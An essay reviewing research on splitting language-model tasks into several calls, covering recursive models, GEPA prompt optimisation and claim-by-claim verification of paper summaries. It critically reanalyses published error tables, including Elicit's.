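*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested a system in which the model writes code to split up its input and call itself on the pieces. On questions that depend on nearly every line of a 131,000-token text, the system raised GPT-5's score from 44 to 56. On questions about pairs of lines, the score rose from 0.1 to 58. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of this work, found that the recursive system did worse on simple lookups than an ordinary call did. Similarly,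 in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), a smaller model trained to delegate caught up with GPT-5.4 only on documents longer than 40,000 tokens.

Splitting a problem across several model calls does not always improve reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports 93.2% accuracy for one chain-of-thought call and 92.3% for a plan carried out over about five calls. The plan used six times as many tokens as the single call.

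For a question about one paper, it therefore makes sense to start with a single call that contains the whole text and a request for the supporting passages. A decomposition is worth trying if this call fails on your test cases, or if the task covers hundreds of papers or needs a judgement about every paragraph.

### Have models taken over the repairs?

Reppert and colleagues expected that language models would eventually write the decompositions, analyse the errors and repair the programs. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this. It runs a program on a few training tasks. A model then reads the traces, scores and any written feedback, and rewrites the prompt for one step. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool of candidates. Later rounds start from candidates that do best on at least one task, which preserves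 prompts that handle unusual cases.

GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9 across six tasks. But it changed only the wording of the prompts, not how the program divided the task. It therefore could not have made Ought's most successful repair to the placebo program, which was to ask about every paragraph instead of one.

Later results are mixed. When Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two newer reasoning models, accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 83% to 90% on one and from 85% to 91% on the other, but neither model improved on questions that required combining facts from several passages. SkillOpt, another optimiser they tested, raised one model's score on those questions from 0.62 to 0.78 on the data used to choose edits, but lowered it by 3 points on new questions. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a GEPA prompt that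 grew from 5 lines to 195, mostly with lessons about individual training tasks, and transferred badly to new ones. Someone still needs to read the repaired prompt and test it on new cases.

Models are also unreliable at diagnosis. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five recent closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to name the step that caused a failure. The models identified the correct step in 43% to 52% of short traces, averaging 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of longer ones, averaging 29. Those traces left out the inputs to each step, so the models might do better with ICE's records, which include them. But an ICE run can contain hundreds of calls, and a model's guess about the faulty one is best treated as a suggestion to test by substitution.

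Models have made more progress at choosing how to split a task. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 39% by itself, 51% when it could write its own decomposition in Zhang and colleagues' system, and 66% when it had the researchers' hints about how to divide the problems. The hints helped most in computer science and mathematics. In computer science, the model's success rate fell from 40% to 11% with its own decompositions but rose to 46% with hints. In mathematics, it fell from 26% to 6% with its own decompositions but rose to 32% with hints.

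### Did outcome-based training win?

The other prediction was that outcome-based training would become dominant by default. It has become a standard way to improve reasoning. In the popular method that Agrawal and colleagues describe, a model makes tens of thousands of attempts or more, and each attempt receives a score only at the end. Scoring takes little effort when a program can check the answer, whereas feedback on individual steps needs many more labels.

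Outcome rewards can also train the decomposition itself. Zhang and colleagues used them to teach a small model to run their recursive system on texts of 64,000 tokens, and the skill carried over to texts of a million tokens. This is close to the end-to-end training that worried Ought.

GEPA is a partial counterexample. On Qwen3 8B, it beat GRPO, a common form of outcome-based training, on five of six tasks with less than a third as many runs. GRPO did better on the sixth, competition maths. These results cover one small model and are weak evidence about training at the largest companies. GEPA's prompts remain readable, so a developer can check whether each step makes sense. But GEPA keeps or rejects a prompt according to its score, so it will keep a badly reasoned step that happens to raise the score.

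## Checking paper summaries claim by claim

A program can also include a step that checks its own work. In the Primer's version, the prompt contains a question, a proposed answer, and a request to judge whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability that the model outputs "Yes". This works on easy cases. For the question "What is 2 + 2?", Stuhlmüller and colleagues got 0.995 for the answer "4" and 0.001 for "5".

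A school maths problem was harder. Beth bakes 4 × 2 dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 6. The bare answer "6" scored 0.07. A full worked solution, correct in every line, still scored only 0.32. Ought's *Checking reasoning steps* then has the model judge one step at a time, assuming that the earlier steps are right:

| Step | Probability that it is correct |
|---|---|
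| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies | 0.76 |
| 12 × 8 = 96 cookies | 0.57 |
| 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each | 0.51 |
| The final answer is 6 | 0.83 |

Each step scores higher than the whole solution did. But errors accumulate over the steps, so the probability that the whole solution is right is the product of the four step scores, 0.18. This is lower than the score from checking the whole solution at once, even though the solution is correct.

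Multiplying the claims' scores always penalises longer summaries. Ten claims at 0.95 each give 0.60, and forty give 0.13. Some of that penalty is deserved, but the rest comes from unfounded doubts, such as the model's doubts about Beth's cookies. In that example, a developer who inspected the lowest-scoring step would find a correct division.

Other ways of combining the scores have their own problems. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, a study of automated fact-checking, used the harmonic mean and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. They avoided taking the lowest score because one mistake by the checker would then decide the result. Some invented scores show the difference:

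| Scores | Product | Harmonic mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 40 claims at 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 9 claims at 0.95, one at 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 39 claims at 0.95, one at 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

The harmonic mean doesn't punish length, but in the last row it accepts a long text with one claim that is almost certainly false.

### Factored verification

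In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) applied step-by-step checking to summaries. Neither the paper nor Elicit's blog post about the same work, also titled *Factored Verification*, mentions ICE. The method is another application of factored cognition and would fit easily into an ICE recipe, but it is not a documented use of the tool.

It has four steps:

1. A model lists the claims in the summary.
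2. A separate call checks each claim against the source text. With the base version of GPT-4, the score is the probability of "Yes". ChatGPT didn't provide probabilities, so it had to quote the source, explain its reasoning and answer yes or no, which counted as 1 or 0.
3. The program multiplies the scores: $P_{\text{summary}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{\text{claim}_i}$.
4. It compares the product with a threshold, which the researchers set using 1,000 other examples.

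A product below the threshold should mean that the summary contains a hallucination. The paper mistakenly has "greater than" in this rule, which would reject the best summaries.

The multiplication also assumes that claims are right or wrong independently, but two claims based on the same misread abstract will probably be wrong together. The Primer's version doesn't need this assumption because it scores each step given the earlier ones.

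A "hallucination" here is any claim that the supplied source doesn't support, even if it is true. Suppose a paper describes how a city introduced a transport policy, and the summary adds that the policy was meant to make the city more sustainable. The addition is a hallucination unless the source gives sustainability as the aim.

### Does splitting catch more errors?

George and Stuhlmüller tested detection on HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with two summaries, one of which contains a subtle hallucination. These are the results on 4,000 examples:

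| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| All claims listed and checked in one prompt | 63.3% | not reported |
| Factored verification | 71.2% | 76.2% |

For ChatGPT, listing the claims made little difference, but checking them in separate calls added about eight points. That is good evidence for separate calls with a weaker model. (The 61.2% comes from HaluEval's creators, so the 63.3% is the closer comparison.)

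For GPT-4, the gain over chain of thought was 0.7 points, which is within sampling error because each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The paper's result is numerically a new best, as it claims, but GPT-4 did about as well by reasoning through the whole summary in one call.

### Finding and correcting errors in summaries

The researchers then turned to a task from Elicit's product. For each of 200 anonymised Elicit search queries, they gave a model the abstracts of the top eight papers and asked for a summary with citations. To save money, they treated each sentence as one claim, checked only sentences with citations, and supplied only the abstracts each sentence cited.

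The same checks can guide a revision:

1. For each sentence, a model writes a critique based on the cited abstracts and decides whether they support the sentence.
2. The program discards the critiques of supported sentences and joins the rest into one list.
3. A model revises the summary to deal with the list and leaves everything else unchanged.

If the list is empty, the summary stays as it is. Elicit describes this as an advantage over ordinary self-correction, in which models often change true statements.

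According to one summary, Propper (2002) found that waiting times were shorter for patients of GP fundholders, British family doctors who held their own budgets for hospital care. GPT-4 flagged this claim because the abstract only states that the study investigated *whether* waiting times were shorter and doesn't give the result. Other equally subtle errors included crediting two papers with a result that only one reported and linking two independent findings.

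George and Stuhlmüller report these error counts before and after revision:

| Model that wrote the summary | Reported errors per summary | Adjusted errors per summary | Summaries with a reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.26 → 0.69 | 0.84 → 0.46 | 63% → 40% |
| ChatGPT | 0.93 → 0.735 | 0.62 → 0.49 | 54% → 42% |
| Claude 2 | 2.32 → 1.43 | 1.55 → 0.95 | 83% → 72% |
| Claude Instant | 2.35 → 1.86 | 1.57 → 1.24 | 87% → 82% |

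Elicit's post gives an average fall of 35%, but that covers only the first three models. With Claude Instant, the average is about 31%.

The adjusted counts are two thirds of the reported ones. The researchers checked GPT-4's labels for about 100 claims. They agreed with all of the "supported" labels but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they assumed that a third of all reported errors were false alarms.

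This adjustment is rough. If GPT-4 had rejected half of the 100 claims, the 95% confidence interval around 66% would run from about 52% to 78%. The researchers also applied the figure to the Claude summaries, although ChatGPT had judged those. They used the same fraction before and after revision, but revision could easily change the share of false alarms.

Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. According to Elicit, the human checkers at first missed more than half of the true errors and found them only after reading the model's reasoning. That reasoning may also have persuaded them to accept some wrong objections. Non-expert contractors did worse, agreeing with one another on only 38% of unsupported claims.

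### Criticism without splitting

For comparison, George and Stuhlmüller had GPT-4 criticise its whole summary in one call and then revise it. Reported errors rose from 1.55 to 2.13 per summary with this method, but fell from 1.55 to 0.51 when each sentence was criticised separately.

Splitting the summary may not explain all of that difference. The single-call prompt asked for feedback that was "VERY harsh long and detailed", while the sentence-level prompt asked for a critique and a yes-or-no decision. A model told to be harsh will criticize even a good summary. The comparison would have been fairer if the single-call prompt had allowed the model to report that nothing was wrong.

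Researchers at Meta developed a similar method, Chain-of-Verification, at about the same time. The model drafts a response, plans questions to check its facts, answers them independently and then writes a final version. George and Stuhlmüller consider it effectively the same as their own method, but Meta's evaluation focused on facts the model had to recall rather than facts in a supplied source. The Meta researchers also found fewer hallucinations when the model answered the checking questions separately.

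### When the critic is also the judge

Two models can affect the reported gains besides the one that wrote the summary. The critic writes the objections used in the revision, and the judge counts the errors afterwards. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, the main results average over several combinations of critic and judge. An appendix gives the combinations separately:

| Summary | Critic | Judge | Errors before → after | Change |
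|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.89 → 0.45 | −49% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1.55 → 0.51 | −67% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.84 → 0.37 | −56% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.97 → 0.66 | −32% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.89 → 0.98 | +10% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 1.55 → 1.19 | −23% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 0.97 → 0.85 | −12% |

The percentages are calculated from the published counts. In the four settings where the critic and judge are the same model, summed errors fall 53%, from 4.25 before revision to 1.99 after. In the three settings where they differ, summed errors fall 11%, from 3.41 to 3.02, and errors rise in one of them.

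One plausible explanation is that the critic wrongly objects to some true statements. The revision then removes them, and the same model, acting as judge, counts fewer errors although the summary hasn't improved. Another is that the two models detect different real errors, so a new judge counts mistakes the critic missed. In that case 11% is too pessimistic. People could settle this by scoring summaries from before and after revision without knowing which was which.

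The Claude results are slightly more encouraging. With ChatGPT as the judge, errors fell by 38% for Claude 2 and 21% for Claude Instant. The paper doesn't name the critic, but the algorithm suggests that each model criticised its own work. If so, the judge hadn't written the critiques.

The appendix also weakens two of Elicit's conclusions. The first is that stronger models write better critiques. On ChatGPT's summaries, GPT-4's critiques led to fewer errors when GPT-4 was the judge (0.45 against 0.98), but ChatGPT's led to fewer when ChatGPT was the judge (0.66 against 0.85). The second is that the method lets weak models supervise stronger ones. In the best test of this, ChatGPT criticised GPT-4's summaries, with GPT-4 as judge. Errors fell by 23%, but the share of summaries with at least one reported error fell only from 69.5% to 67%.

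Even the ranking of the unrevised summaries depends on which model judges them, since GPT-4 and ChatGPT each found more errors in its own summaries than in the other's.

The main results also seem to contain a small mistake. GPT-4's "before" figure of 1.26 is the average of 1.55 and 0.97, but the appendix labels the 0.97 as a result for ChatGPT's summaries. GPT-4's two rows, 1.55 and 0.84, average 1.195. Correcting this would reduce GPT-4's improvement from 45% to 42%, which matters much less than the choice of judge.

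### Does splitting help better checkers?

The HaluEval results suggested that splitting helps weak models more than strong ones. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared several ways of splitting text with several checkers, and they offer a simple model of why:

$$\text{gain} = A(k_d)(1 - E) - A(k_o)(1 - e_r)$$

$A(k_o)$ is the checker's accuracy on the original text, and $A(k_d)$ is its accuracy on the simpler pieces. The error rate in finding evidence for the original text is $e_r$. $E$ includes the evidence-finding errors accumulated over all the pieces, plus any errors made in splitting the text.

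Suppose $E$ is 10% and $e_r$ is 5%. If a weak checker judges 70% of whole texts and 85% of pieces correctly, its overall accuracy rises from 66.5% to 76.5% when it checks pieces instead of whole texts. If a strong checker judges 90% of whole texts and 93% of pieces correctly, its overall accuracy drops from 85.5% to 83.7%, because the pieces aren't much easier for it.

Their experiments mostly fit this account. On claims from Wikipedia, the method that split text most finely raised the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims) of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered the balanced accuracy of a stronger checker, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. On longer answers written by ChatGPT, GPT-4o-mini improved from 65.3% to 67.3% when each answer was split into about five claims, but fell to 57.9% with about nine. In another test, the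 best number of claims was never higher than the number of sentences, which supports George and Stuhlmüller's shortcut of treating each sentence as a claim.

These experiments searched for new evidence for every claim, whereas factored verification starts with the source, so it should suffer less from bad evidence. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper on that checker, tested splitting with the source document supplied. GPT-4's performance barely changed, while time and cost rose two- to fourfold. Together with HaluEval, this is fairly good evidence that splitting short summaries did little to improve *detection* by a model at GPT-4's level.

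*CREDENCE* (2026), a later paper, describes a failure that splitting claims can prevent. If the evidence supports two parts of a claim and contradicts a third, a checker looking at the whole claim may accept it because of the two supported parts. Splitting exposes the contradicted part, provided that the program doesn't then take a majority vote. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same failure in claims that the splitting step had left whole. Checking by sentence is therefore risky when a sentence contains several findings.

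Each piece also needs its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims raised the F1 score, a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms, by about 0.06 on one dataset when every subclaim came with matching evidence. Splitting gave almost no benefit on that dataset when every subclaim came with the evidence for the whole claim, and it lowered the score by about 0.07 on another dataset when the evidence wasn't matched. This favours supplying only the cited abstracts, as George and Stuhlmüller did.

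Splitting a claim into subquestions may be unnecessary for models that reason at length. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting lowered accuracy on numerical claims because some subquestions drew the model towards side issues. Generating several lines of reasoning and picking the best already covered the different aspects of a claim.

Splitting text into claims is now fairly reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from longer answers. All but one were faithful to the original, though thirteen couldn't be understood on their own, for instance because they used "he" without saying who. The model missed only three claims. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about veterinary medicine, found faults in 11 of 120 split passages, but correcting them changed the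 average score by only 0.006.

If you have a strong model and a short summary, it makes sense to try one careful call first. Checking each claim separately is still useful when you need to know which sentence is wrong, and it leaves a human reviewer with much less work.

### How often do current models get papers wrong?

The 2023 error counts are out of date. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers, though their true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, made a few errors, but they made different ones.

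Omissions were a bigger problem. On questions about methods, the models often failed to consider the sample size, the country where the study took place or possible errors in the paper. Claim-by-claim checking can't detect omissions, because it examines only what the summary contains. For example, a summary could pass every check without mentioning that a trial had twelve participants.

In late 2025, Elicit's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5* rated 62% of the claims in the model's research reports as well supported and 31% as poorly supported. For Sonnet 4.5, the previous best model for the task, the figures were 54% and 40%. By contrast, Opus 4.5 was 96.5% accurate at answering questions and extracting data from papers. These results suggest that combining many papers is still much harder than reading one. "Poorly supported" is probably a broader category than "hallucinated", so the 31% figure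 doesn't mean that almost a third of the claims were invented.

### What Elicit does now

Elicit has moved from summarising abstracts to running an agent. Elicit said in August 2026 that its Research Agent searches papers, clinical trials, patents and the web, then produces reports with a citation for each sentence. According to Elicit's help pages, the agent can divide a question into independent pieces and give them to up to ten sub-agents at once. Users can open each sub-agent's session to see its work, much as ICE users open a branch of a trace.

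Elicit also lists process supervision, combining several models, and double-checking with custom models among its methods for reducing hallucinations. These descriptions are too general to show whether factored verification is still part of the product. Elicit warns that its tool can still miss a paper's nuance or misunderstand what a source refers to.

Elicit has improved on the 2023 design by giving the model that judges data extraction both a gold-standard answer and the full text of the paper, which it found more trustworthy than using either alone. A judge with a trusted answer is less likely to repeat the critic's mistakes. Extraction was 94% accurate by this method in March 2025. In May 2026, Elicit reported 96% accuracy in an evaluation across 994 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence.

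Elicit has also begun to measure omissions. It reports that its agent raised 76.7% of the key considerations on BioDecisionBench, a benchmark for decisions about drug development, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5. Elicit built both the benchmark and the agent, so an outside test would be more convincing.
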